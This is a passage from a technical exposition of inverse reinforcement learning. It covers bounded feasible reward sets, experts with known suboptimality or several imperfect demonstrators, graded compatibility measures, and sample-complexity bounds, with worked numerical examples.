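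Estimation makes the restriction harder to satisfy. Suppose there is one decision, the true rewards are 1 and −1, and $\lambda=1$. The expert then plays the better action 88.1% of the time, which is the most that rewards in $[-1,1]$ allow. In 100 observations, the action's frequency will exceed this limit close to half the time. When it does, no reward in $[-1,1]$ fits the estimated policy, and the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated reward sets is undefined. An action that never appears in the data causes a worse problem, since its estimated log-probability is minus infinity. The centroid method avoids this by replacing very small estimated probabilities with a fixed minimum.

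Errors in the transitions are sometimes easier to repair. In the earlier problem with one choice between $a$ and $b$, the estimated model raised the reward of $a$ from 1 to 1.4. Dividing all rewards by 1.4 would lower the predicted frequency of $a$ from 69% to 64%. Subtracting 0.4 from the rewards of both actions at stage 1 instead gives $(1,0.6,1,-1)$, which lies in the interval. The prediction stays at 69%, because adding the same constant to every reward at a stage does not change the predicted frequencies. Such a shift cannot bring the rewards at a stage into the interval if they differ by more than 2.

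We can also bound the soft values and the soft advantages, $\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$, instead of the rewards. For processes with a discount factor $\gamma$, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* shows that limits of $(2+\lambda\log|\mathcal A|)/(1-\gamma)$ on the absolute size of both are large enough to include every reward in $[-1,1]$. The argument above gives a smaller limit for the advantages. The log odds are at most $2/(\lambda(1-\gamma))$ and the most likely action has a probability of at least $1/|\mathcal A|$, so

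$$-\lambda\log\pi(a|s)\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma}+\lambda\log|\mathcal A|.$$

With two actions, $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this is 20.7, compared with 26.9 in the paper. The looser constant does no harm, since the paper only needs a set that contains the cube. The paper also lets the limit on the advantages grow until it covers the expert's rarest action, which a fixed interval for the rewards doesn't allow, so its set of rewards is never empty for an expert who plays every action.

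The same paper covers a related model in which the expert's action probabilities are proportional to $e^{Q/\beta}$, but $Q$ is the value of acting optimally afterwards, without bonuses. The action gap is then $\beta$ times the log odds between the most likely action and the action in question. The gap cannot exceed $2(H-h+1)$, so the limit on the odds is the same as before, with $\beta$ in place of $\lambda$.

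### What a known scale makes it possible to learn

The fixed scale can make the bounded set empty, but it also makes the data more informative. Cao and colleagues show that a single policy never determines $V$, but that an observer can recover the reward function up to a constant from two soft-optimal experts who share it and face sufficiently different transitions or discount factors. They note that earlier work with several environments but no entropy bonus recovers a state-only reward only up to a constant and a scale.

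The problem with the choice between $a$ and $b$ shows how this works. Let $x$ be the reward of $a$ minus that of $b$, and $y$ the reward in the good state minus that in the bad one. Action $a$ leads to the good state with probability 0.9 and $b$ with probability 0.5, so the log odds of $a$ are $x+0.4y$ when $\lambda=1$. If the two actions swap their effects, the log odds become $x-0.4y$. An observer who sees the expert play $a$ 69% of the time in the original environment and 31% in the other solves

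$$x+0.4y=0.8,\qquad x-0.4y=-0.8,$$

and finds $x=0$ and $y=2$. In $[-1,1]$, the final rewards must then be exactly 1 and −1, while the common reward of $a$ and $b$ can be anything in the interval. An optimal expert would always play $a$ in the original environment and $b$ in the other, which reveals only that $|x|\le 0.4y$.

If the data determine a reward up to an added constant, some choice of that constant puts every reward inside the interval only if the largest and smallest rewards differ by at most 2. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which the data determine the reward this way when the horizon is finite and the reward is the same at every stage. Roughly, the available actions must produce enough different patterns of visits to the states.

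Requiring the reward to depend only on the state can rule out every reward, even without bounds on its values. For a state-only reward, differences in log-probability between actions must match differences in the expected next value. Cao and colleagues write this as a system with $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ equations and $|\mathcal S|$ unknowns, which usually has no solution for an arbitrary policy. In that case, they suggest a least-squares solution, which keeps the reward's dependence on actions small. By contrast, an optimal expert's state-only feasible set always contains the zero reward.

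### Experts who lose a known amount

An analyst may know roughly how much the expert loses without knowing how the expert chooses. Lazzati and colleagues, in *Reward Compatibility*, let the loss lie between two known numbers $L$ and $U$ and define the feasible set as

$$\mathcal R^{L,U}=\big\{r\in[-1,1]^{\mathcal S\times\mathcal A\times H}:\ L\le \max_\pi J(\pi;r)-J(\pi^E;r)\le U\big\}.$$

As before, $J$ is the expected total reward from the starting distribution. Setting $L=U=0$ gives the set for an expert who is optimal from that distribution.

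Multiplying a reward by $c$ multiplies the loss by $c$. If $L=0$, shrinking a reward keeps it in the set, so rescaling still works. If $L>0$, shrinking a reward can push its loss below $L$, which removes it from the set. The zero reward has zero loss, so it is in the set exactly when $L=0$.

Suppose an expert chooses once, uniformly at random, between actions $a$ and $b$. The expert's expected reward is the average of $r(a)$ and $r(b)$, while the best action gives the larger of the two, so the loss is $|r(a)-r(b)|/2$. If rewards lie in $[-1,1]$, the loss is at most 1, so no reward is feasible when $L=1.5$. When $L=0.5$ and $U=1$, the two rewards must differ by at least 1. The feasible set is then two separate triangles in the square $[-1,1]^2$, one where $a$ is better and one where $b$ is better. So for positive $L$, the feasible set need not be convex or even connected.

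There is a general test for emptiness. Let $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at stage $h$. The lead of $\pi$ over the expert is the sum of the rewards weighted by $d^\pi-d^{\pi^E}$. To maximise it, we set each reward to 1 or −1 according to the sign of its weight, so the largest possible loss is

$$\max_\pi\sum_{h,s,a}\big|d^\pi_h(s,a)-d^{\pi^E}_h(s,a)\big|.$$

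The set is non-empty exactly when $L$ is no larger than this sum, because gradually shrinking the worst reward to zero produces every smaller loss. For the random expert with one decision, the sum is 1. With two decisions, where each first action leads to a different state, the sum is 2.5, so some bounded reward gives the expert a loss of 1.5.

### A graded measure of compatibility

A feasible set treats every reward outside it as equally wrong. Lazzati and colleagues illustrate the problem with an expert who chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup is infeasible, and so is a reward of 0 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup. But the expert loses only 0.01 under the former and 1 under the latter. They propose to use this loss as a measure of incompatibility:

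$$\overline{\mathcal C}(r)=\max_\pi J(\pi;r)-J(\pi^E;r).$$

If the expert's loss is known to lie in the interval $[L,U]$, a reward's incompatibility is the distance from the expert's loss under that reward to the interval. This measure still ranks rewards when the feasible set is empty. For the random expert with $L=1.5$ and $U=2$, the reward $(1,-1)$ has an incompatibility of 0.5 and the zero reward has an incompatibility of 1.5.

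The measure also changes gradually in cases where the feasible set changes abruptly. In an example from the same paper, the agent acts once, in one of many states. In every state, action $a_1$ has the same unknown reward $\theta$, between −1 and 1, and action $a_2$ has reward 0. If the expert plays $a_1$ everywhere, every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert plays $a_2$ in one state and $a_1$ in the rest, only $\theta=0$ is feasible. An observer who wants the exact feasible set must therefore check every state, which is impractical if there are millions. But with 1,000 equally likely starting states, that single exception gives $\theta=1$ an incompatibility of only 0.001.

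An infinite set of rewards is also awkward for an algorithm to output. Lazzati and colleagues instead give the algorithm one reward and a threshold $\Delta$, and it checks whether the reward's incompatibility is at most $\Delta$. It estimates the expert's total reward by averaging over the demonstrations, and estimates the best achievable total from separate exploration data. If the estimated incompatibility is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, accepting estimates up to $\Delta-\varepsilon$ excludes every reward whose true incompatibility is above $\Delta$, but may also reject some between $\Delta-2\varepsilon$ and $\Delta$. Accepting estimates up to $\Delta+\varepsilon$ keeps every reward whose true incompatibility is at most $\Delta$, but may also admit some up to $\Delta+2\varepsilon$.

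But the measure depends on the scale of the reward, and the interval sets only an upper limit on that scale. Dividing the bad muffin reward by 100 gives $(0,0.01,0)$, whose incompatibility is 0.01, the same as the good reward's. An analyst comparing rewards of different sizes should therefore normalise them first, for example by dividing the loss by the difference between the best and worst achievable totals. This gives 0.01 for the good reward and 1 for the bad one, whether or not it is divided by 100.

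### Several imperfect demonstrators

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine demonstrators who are all imperfect, possibly in different ways. The process never ends, and $d^k(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that demonstrator $k$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. These shares add up to 1, and the demonstrator's average reward is $\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d^k(s,a)$. The analyst declares an upper limit $\varepsilon^k$, the slack, on how far this falls below the best achievable average. A reward is feasible if it respects every declared limit, which is the case exactly when some function $v$ satisfies

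$$v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)v(s')\ge r(s,a),\qquad (1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)v(s)-\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,d^k(s,a)\le\varepsilon^k$$

for all states, actions and demonstrators, where $\mu_0$ is the starting distribution. The inequality on the left makes $v$ at least as large as the best achievable value. The other one limits how far each demonstrator falls short of it. Both are linear, and each new demonstrator can only shrink the set.

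A slack of 0.1 is meaningful only if the reward has a fixed scale, so Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all states and actions. This rules out the zero reward but still allows a constant reward of $1/(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|)$, which makes every policy equally good and therefore satisfies every constraint, as they acknowledge.

The feasible set is therefore never empty, however badly the analyst misjudges the demonstrators. If one demonstrator always plays $a$, another always plays $b$, and the analyst declares both optimal, the only reward left is 1/2 for each action, which is uninformative.

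Averaging any normalised reward with the constant reward, with positive weight $t$ on the original, multiplies every loss by $t$ and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. No loss exceeds 1 under this normalisation, so the average is feasible if $t$ is at most the smallest slack. When every slack is positive, the feasible set therefore contains rewards that produce every possible ranking of policies, though perhaps only with small differences in value between policies.

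Kim and colleagues propose several ways to avoid constant rewards. If the analyst knows that one demonstrator outperforms another by some positive amount, adding this as a constraint rules them out. Another constraint imposes a margin on actions that no demonstrator takes. A constant reward still satisfies this constraint if the margin is no larger than the smallest slack, because raising $v$ by the same amount everywhere creates the margin without exceeding any slack. Their main method selects the feasible reward that maximises the demonstrators' average lead over a baseline policy known to be poor. A constant reward gives no lead, so the method avoids it whenever a feasible reward gives a positive lead.

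### How close does the set come to the right one?

The guarantees of Kim and colleagues concern the largest loss that any feasible reward assigns to the truly optimal policy, whose shares of time are $d^\star$. If the declared slacks are correct, this loss is at most

$$\min\big\{\|d-d^\star\|_1+\varepsilon\big\},$$

where the minimum is over weighted averages $(d,\varepsilon)$ of the demonstrators' pairs $(d^k,\varepsilon^k)$. Suppose there is one state and two actions, $a$ is optimal, and a single demonstrator plays $a$ 90% of the time with a slack of 0.1. The bound is $0.2+0.1=0.3$. The feasible rewards are those in which $b$ earns at most 1/9 more than $a$, so the actual largest loss is 0.11. It cannot reach zero while every slack is positive, because a reward that ranks $b$ above $a$ by a small amount always survives.

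Another theorem is meant for demonstrators who are all far from optimal but together cover the task. It guarantees a loss of at most $\delta$ if, for every reward $\tilde r$ that assigns the optimal policy a larger loss, there are a reference reward $r'$ and a demonstrator that meet three conditions. The optimal policy must be optimal under $r'$, the demonstrator's loss under $r'$ must fall short of its slack by at most $\delta$, and the optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator must be larger under $\tilde r$ than under $r'$.

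This condition is very hard to meet. Let $\tilde r$ put all the reward on one action that the optimal policy never takes. The optimal policy then earns zero reward, so it does no better than any other policy. Under $r'$ it did at least as well as every other policy, so its margin over them cannot have increased. The condition therefore requires $\delta$ to be at least as large as the loss under every such $\tilde r$. With a single state, that loss is 1, the largest possible. The feasible set may still be accurate, since the condition is only sufficient, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

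The experiments give some evidence that coverage helps. Kim and colleagues use a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that can serve as shortcuts. In one series, demonstrator $k$ knows $k$ of the portals, so later demonstrators are better. In the other, each demonstrator knows a single, different portal. The slack is always 0.1, and each demonstrator provides 100 runs of 40 steps. They compare against maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that all demonstrators are soft-optimal and fits one reward to the combined data. The table gives the loss that the selected reward assigns to the optimal policy, averaged over 20 random maps.

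| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 | Loss with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The series with one portal each is more interesting because the loss falls by almost nine tenths even though no demonstrator is close to optimal. However, the loss is an imperfect score, since a constant reward would get the best possible loss of 0. Shrinking the differences between rewards also lowers the loss without improving the ranking of policies.

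An experiment with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, uses a score without this weakness. The model solves arithmetic problems by calling five tools. Each of five demonstrators uses one tool correctly and makes dummy calls for the others. The score is how often the learned model rates the correct response above one with at most one wrong call. It rises from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five, averaged over 10 runs. The maximum-entropy method averages 0.323, below the 0.5 that a constant reward would get, because it learns to favour the dummy calls that make up most of the data.

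## How much data is needed to learn the bounded feasible set?

As an analyst collects more data, the estimated bounded feasible set approaches the true one, because small errors in the transitions change the set only slightly. To say how much data is enough, we need to restrict rewards to a fixed interval, since otherwise the Hausdorff distance between two feasible sets is either zero or infinite. In 2023, Metelli and colleagues proved lower and upper bounds on the amount of data needed that grow at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors. For a problem of modest size, however, the upper bound is hundreds of thousands of times larger than the lower bound.

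### The learning goal

In the most favourable setting, the learner can choose any state, action and stage, and observes one random next state and one action from the expert policy. This kind of access is called a generative model, and a simulator can provide it. After some number of samples the learner stops and computes the feasible set $\hat{\mathcal R}$ of the estimated problem. The goal is

$$\mathbb P\big(\mathcal H(\mathcal R,\hat{\mathcal R})\le\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

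where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure. Only values of $\varepsilon$ below 1 require any data, because two bounded feasible sets are never further apart than 1.

An error of $\varepsilon$ in every reward changes the best achievable total by at most $H\varepsilon$. An agent trained on the estimated reward loses at most $2H\varepsilon$, as shown earlier, and it can lose that much. Suppose the first action commits the agent to one of two tracks, and the true reward is $\varepsilon$ at every stage on one and $-\varepsilon$ on the other. If the estimated reward is 0 on both, the agent may choose the worse track and lose $2H\varepsilon$.

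Total reward ranges from $-H$ to $H$, so the loss is guaranteed to be at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the full range. With $H=12$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the agent loses at most 2.4 out of a range of 24. Keeping the loss to at most a fixed number $\ell$ instead requires $\varepsilon=\ell/(2H)$. Sample sizes grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, which is then $4H^2/\ell^2$, so a fixed loss target adds a factor of $4H^2$. Metelli and colleagues leave open how many samples are necessary if only the loss matters.

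The guarantee applies to the set as a whole, so any reward the learner picks from $\hat{\mathcal R}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of some feasible reward, which need not be the expert's own. Metelli and colleagues list as an open question what the guarantee implies for a reward selected by a particular rule, such as maximizing the margin.

### What makes the set hard to learn?

For every algorithm that achieves the goal, there is a problem in which the expected number of samples is at least

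$$\frac{1}{1024}\,\frac{H^3|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac12\log\frac1\delta+\frac{|\mathcal S|}{5}\right).$$

Metelli and colleagues proved this lower bound for transitions that can differ from stage to stage. It holds even if the learner knows the expert policy. The two terms in brackets come from two families of difficult problems.

The term with $\log(1/\delta)$ comes from a problem like searching for a biased coin. In each of many states, every action normally leads to $s_+$ or $s_-$ with equal probability, and the agent then stays in $s_+$ or $s_-$ until the end. The expert plays $a_0$. At one stage, in one of the many states, some other action $a_*$ may instead reach $s_+$ with probability $1/2+b$. The learner doesn't know whether such an action exists or where.

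Suppose the reward is −1 in $s_+$ and 1 in $s_-$, and $n$ stages remain after the choice. If $a_*$ is biased, it loses $2bn$ in future rewards compared with $a_0$, so its immediate reward can be up to $2bn$ higher without making the expert suboptimal. If $a_*$ is not biased, its immediate reward can't be higher than that of $a_0$. The smallest change that removes a $2bn$ advantage moves both immediate rewards by $bn$, so the two feasible sets are at least $bn$ apart. If this distance exceeds $2\varepsilon$, no estimated set can be within $\varepsilon$ of both, and the learner has to determine whether $a_*$ is biased.

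A bias of about $2\varepsilon/n$ is therefore large enough to matter. Detecting a bias of $b$ takes on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/b^2$ samples, which is $H^2\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ when $n$ is a constant fraction of the horizon. The learner has to test nearly every action in nearly every state at a constant fraction of the stages, which multiplies the total by $H|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$.

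The other family has many possible next states. The expert's action leads to each of $m$ states with equal probability. Any other action makes half of them slightly more likely and half slightly less likely, and the learner must work out which half is which. Metelli and colleagues choose at least $2^{m/5}$ such patterns that differ enough to keep their feasible sets apart. Identifying one of them takes information proportional to $m$, and each sample supplies only a little, so the learner needs many samples even if it may fail half the time. The coin search, by contrast, needs fewer samples as $\delta$ grows.

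If the transitions are the same at every stage, the learner can pool samples from different stages. Both the lower bound and the matching upper bound then grow as $H^2$ instead of $H^3$.

### Why the number of states enters twice

The learner has to sample every state-action pair, which gives the factor $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$. The additional factor $|\mathcal S|$ in the brackets is there because the estimate has to be accurate for all rewards at once.

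For a single reward with a known value function $V$, the transitions matter only through one number per action, the expected next value. But the bounded feasible set contains rewards with many different value functions. Whatever errors the learner makes in estimating the transition probabilities, one of these functions may be high where the estimates are too high and low where they are too low, so that the errors add up instead of partly cancelling.

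Suppose an action leads to each of 20 states with equal probability, and the learner has 10,000 samples. If we fix in advance a $V$ that is 1 in ten of the states and −1 in the others, the average error in the expected next value is about 0.008. If we instead choose the signs after seeing the errors in the estimated probabilities, so as to maximize the error in the expected next value, the average is about 0.035. Reducing this to 0.008 takes 19 times as many samples. When the next states are equally likely, this factor is one less than the number of states.

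Earlier analyses by Metelli and colleagues in 2021 and by Lindner and colleagues don't contain this factor. Metelli and colleagues explain that those analyses compare the sets through a reference pair of rewards, so they can bound the error for one value function at a time. The factor also appears in reward-free exploration, where the data must also be good enough for any reward because the agent learns which one to maximise only after gathering the data.

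The proof technique also affects the result. A simpler bound on the total error in the probabilities would give a factor of $|\mathcal S|\log(1/\delta)$. Metelli and colleagues use a sharper inequality that gives $|\mathcal S|+\log(1/\delta)$. For 20 states and $\delta=0.01$, the two factors are about 92 and 25.

### Uniform sampling in numbers

The algorithm that matches the lower bound up to logarithms is very simple. In each round, it takes one sample of every action in every state at every stage and updates the estimated transitions. It stops when the continuity theorem guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$. With a known expert policy, Metelli and colleagues bound the number of samples by

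$$\frac{8H^3|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|H}{\delta}+(|\mathcal S|-1)\,C\right),$$

where $C$ is a logarithmic factor that depends on all the quantities in the formula.

With 20 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 12, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the lower bound is about 85,000 samples, or 89 for each combination of state, action and stage. The upper bound is about 28 billion, or 29 million for each combination, which is about 330,000 times larger. The constants 8 and 1/1024 account for a factor of 8,192, and the bracketed terms, about 255 and 6.3, account for the remaining factor of 40.

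Both figures are rough. In the preprint, the proof of the $|\mathcal S|$ term in the lower bound assumes a horizon of at least 131. For the lower bound, the coin search alone gives about 46,000 samples for the sizes used here. For the upper bound, solving the stopping condition numerically gives about 34 billion.

Much of the gap comes from the upper bound. A plan that fixes the sample sizes in advance needs far fewer samples. By a standard inequality, $n$ samples of one action give, with probability at least $1-\delta'$, a total error in the probabilities of at most

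$$\|p_h(\cdot|s,a)-\hat p_h(\cdot|s,a)\|_1\le\frac{\sqrt{|\mathcal S|-1}+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta')}}{\sqrt n}.$$

The rescaling argument requires $2(H-h)$ times this error to be at most $\varepsilon$. Dividing $\delta$ equally among all 960 combinations gives

$$n_h=\left(\frac{2(H-h)}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\left(\sqrt{|\mathcal S|-1}+\sqrt{2\log\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|H}{\delta}}\right)^2.$$

This is about 4 million samples per combination at stage 1 and none at stage 12, where the next state doesn't matter. The total is about 1.4 billion, a twentieth of 28 billion. The plan needs fewer samples because it samples late stages less and doesn't have to check after every round whether it can stop. The remaining gap is a factor of about 16,000, so an analyst can use the matching rates to see how the requirement grows, but not to decide how many samples to collect.

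Rescaling the estimated rewards to keep them inside the interval doubles the guaranteed error, so it quadruples the sample size in this argument. If estimated rewards could slightly exceed 1 in absolute value, a quarter of the samples would be enough, but the powers of $H$, $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ would stay the same.

These numbers are all for a learner that already knows the expert's policy. If the expert is deterministic, one observation in each state at each stage reveals the policy. If the expert is stochastic, the learner must find every action the expert plays, however rarely. An action with probability 0.001 has a 1% chance of not appearing in 4,600 observed choices, and missing it can move the feasible set by a fixed distance. The theorems for this case therefore assume that the expert plays every action in its support with at least a known probability $\Delta$.

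### Exploring from a starting state

A robot in a real building has to start each run from the same place and walk to a state before it can try an action there. Some states may be almost unreachable, so no reasonable number of runs makes the error small everywhere. Metelli and colleagues suggest measuring the expected error under whichever policy makes it largest, so that rarely visited states count for less.

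AceIRL, the algorithm of Lindner and colleagues, works in this setting. It keeps a confidence interval for the reward of each action in each state at each stage, which narrows as samples accumulate. In each iteration, it computes a policy that explores where more data would help most, runs that policy for a number of episodes, and updates the intervals. It stops when the remaining uncertainty can affect the result from the starting state only slightly. A refined version ignores regions that no plausibly optimal policy would visit, and the number of samples it needs depends on the problem's action gaps.

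Lindner and colleagues show that uniform sampling with a generative model needs on the order of $H^5R_{\max}^2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|/\varepsilon^2$ samples for their criterion, up to logarithms, and that AceIRL matches this in the worst case. The power of $H$ is higher than in the bound for the Hausdorff distance because $\varepsilon$ now limits an error in total reward. Limiting the loss through the Hausdorff distance also gives $H^5$, since it multiplies $H^3$ by the factor of $4H^2$ above.

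Metelli and colleagues object that the reward AceIRL recovers need not lie in a preset interval such as $[-1,1]$. The algorithm assumes that the expert's true reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$, but an estimated reward can exceed this limit, as described earlier. Lindner and colleagues judge an estimated reward only by its optimal policies, which rescaling doesn't change, so exceeding the limit is harmless under their criterion. It matters if the goal is to recover the bounded set itself.

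A more serious weakness is that the criterion is easy to satisfy. It requires that for each true feasible reward, some estimated reward leads to a policy that is nearly optimal for it. Suppose the learner knows which actions the expert plays but nothing about the transitions. The 0 and −1 reward described earlier is feasible under any estimated model, and it leads to a policy that is optimal for every true feasible reward. The criterion also requires that for each estimated reward, the policy trained on it does well under some true feasible reward, and the zero reward always qualifies. The learner can therefore meet the criterion without sampling the transitions, which helps explain why the criterion can miss differences that the metric of Zhao and colleagues detects.

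Zhao and colleagues propose an algorithm for the same setting that meets a stricter requirement. It first explores without any reward to find a policy that covers the environment well, then collects data with that policy and estimates the reward mapping, which turns values and gaps into rewards. The estimate has to be accurate for every pair $(V,A)$ in the box and for every policy. For small $\varepsilon$ this takes on the order of

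$$\frac{H^4|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes of $H$ steps each, up to logarithms. After adding the cost of covering all rewards at once, Zhao and colleagues arrive at the same rate for AceIRL, although for its weaker criterion.

The theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most $H^{-9}(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|)^{-6}$, which is about $7\times10^{-22}$ for 20 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 12. At any accuracy an analyst might want in practice, the initial exploration phase can require most of the data. The result describes how the data requirement grows as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

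### Learning from recordings

Often the learner can't explore and has only recorded runs. Zhao and colleagues assume that a behaviour policy produced these runs, and that each visited state comes with either an action chosen by the expert or a label indicating whether the expert would ever take the recorded action. They measure the error under an evaluation policy that the analyst chooses.

The data are useful only if the behaviour policy visits the same places as the evaluation policy. To quantify this, they divide the evaluation policy's probability of each state and action at each stage by the behaviour policy's probability, add up these ratios and divide the sum by $H|\mathcal S|$. An upper limit on the result is called the concentrability coefficient, $C^\star$. The required number of episodes is on the order of

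$$\frac{H^4|\mathcal S|\,C^\star\log\mathcal N}{\varepsilon^2},$$

plus a term that grows only as $1/\varepsilon$. Here $\mathcal N$ is the number of value functions needed to approximate all those under consideration. For the full box, $\log\mathcal N$ is roughly proportional to the number of states, which is the price of covering all rewards. An analyst who wants to test only 1,000 particular pairs $(V,A)$ can replace it with $\log 1000$, or about 7.

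$C^\star$ can be small or very large, depending on the behaviour policy. For example, suppose a combination lock has two states, open and shut, with 4 actions and 12 stages. The lock starts open, one action keeps it open, and any other action shuts it permanently. The evaluation policy always takes the action that keeps it open. If the behaviour policy takes that action 90% of the time, $C^\star$ is about 1.06. If it chooses uniformly at random, the lock is still open after $h$ choices with probability $4^{-h}$, and $C^\star$ is about 930,000.

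Restricting every reward under consideration to $[-1,1]$ lets Zhao and colleagues reduce the $H^4$ in the sample size to $H^3$ in one case, when the evaluation policy is the expert's. The reduction comes from the variance of the next value, which determines the estimate's random error at each stage. Along the expert's runs, these variances sum to at most the variance of the total reward. With rewards in $[-1,1]$, that is at most $H^2$, or 144 for $H=12$.

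Without the restriction on rewards, the variances can add up to much more. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be either of two states, whose values at stage $h$ are $13-h$ and $-(13-h)$. This pair lies in the box, but the variances add up to $11^2+10^2+\dots+1^2=506$, and the rewards it produces are as large as 12. In general the sum can grow as $H^3$ instead of $H^2$. Guaranteeing the smaller sum therefore requires bounding the rewards themselves, in addition to the bounds on values and gaps that replaced the interval in the reward mapping.

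If the recordings are complete runs of a deterministic expert, $C^\star$ is at most 1, and about $H^3|\mathcal S|\log\mathcal N/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough. But the error then measures only the rewards the expert collects. The recordings contain no information about where other actions lead, so the estimated rewards of those actions can be inaccurate even when the error is small.

Zhao and colleagues also prove lower bounds of order $H^2|\mathcal S|C^\star\min\{|\mathcal S|,|\mathcal A|\}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for recordings and $H^3|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\min\{|\mathcal S|,|\mathcal A|\}/\varepsilon^2$ for exploration. These match the upper bounds' dependence on the number of states only if there are at least as many actions as states, which is unusual. With 20 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 12, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 720 for recordings and 60 for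 exploration, before counting constants and logarithms.

### When more data does not help

Some gaps in recorded data remain however many runs the analyst collects. An action's effect stays unknown in any state where the behaviour policy never takes it, and so does the expert's choice in any state the policy never reaches. Under the stricter definition of feasibility, missing one state at every stage leaves only the nearly constant rewards described earlier.

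Lazzati and colleagues respond in *Offline Inverse RL* by adopting the weaker definition and learning two sets instead of one. The inner set contains the rewards that are feasible for every possible version of the unseen transitions, and the outer set contains those that are feasible for at least one.

In the earlier problem with one choice, action $a$ leads to the good state with probability 0.9. Suppose we learn this probability from the data but never observe action $b$. With final rewards of 1 and −1, action $a$ is worth its immediate reward plus 0.8, while $b$ is worth its immediate reward plus anything from −1 to 1. A reward function belongs to the inner set if the immediate reward for $a$ is at least 0.2 more than for $b$, and to the outer set if it is at most 1.8 less. The original reward function, which gives both actions 1, is in the outer set but not the inner one. Lowering the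 immediate reward for $b$ to 0.8 gives a reward function that is in both sets.

With finite data, the analyst also has to allow for random error in the observed transitions. One of Lazzati and colleagues' two algorithms does this by shrinking the inner set and enlarging the outer one. With high probability, every reward in the estimated inner set is then feasible, and the estimated outer set contains every feasible reward. This adjustment requires more samples than estimating the two sets without it.

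Large state spaces cause a different difficulty. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an analyst can often avoid visiting every state by assuming that transition probabilities and rewards are linear in a small number of features, so that the number of samples depends on the number of features. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) show that this assumption is not enough to learn the feasible set efficiently. The transitions may be easy to learn, but the expert's choice in a single state can still remove most of the set, as in the earlier example with one unknown reward $\theta$.

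To rule out such an exception, the learner has to see every state. If a million states appear at random with equal probability, this takes about 14 million observations on average. The graded measure of compatibility described earlier avoids this requirement. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli give an algorithm for it, and under the linear assumption, the number of samples the algorithm needs does not depend on the number of states.
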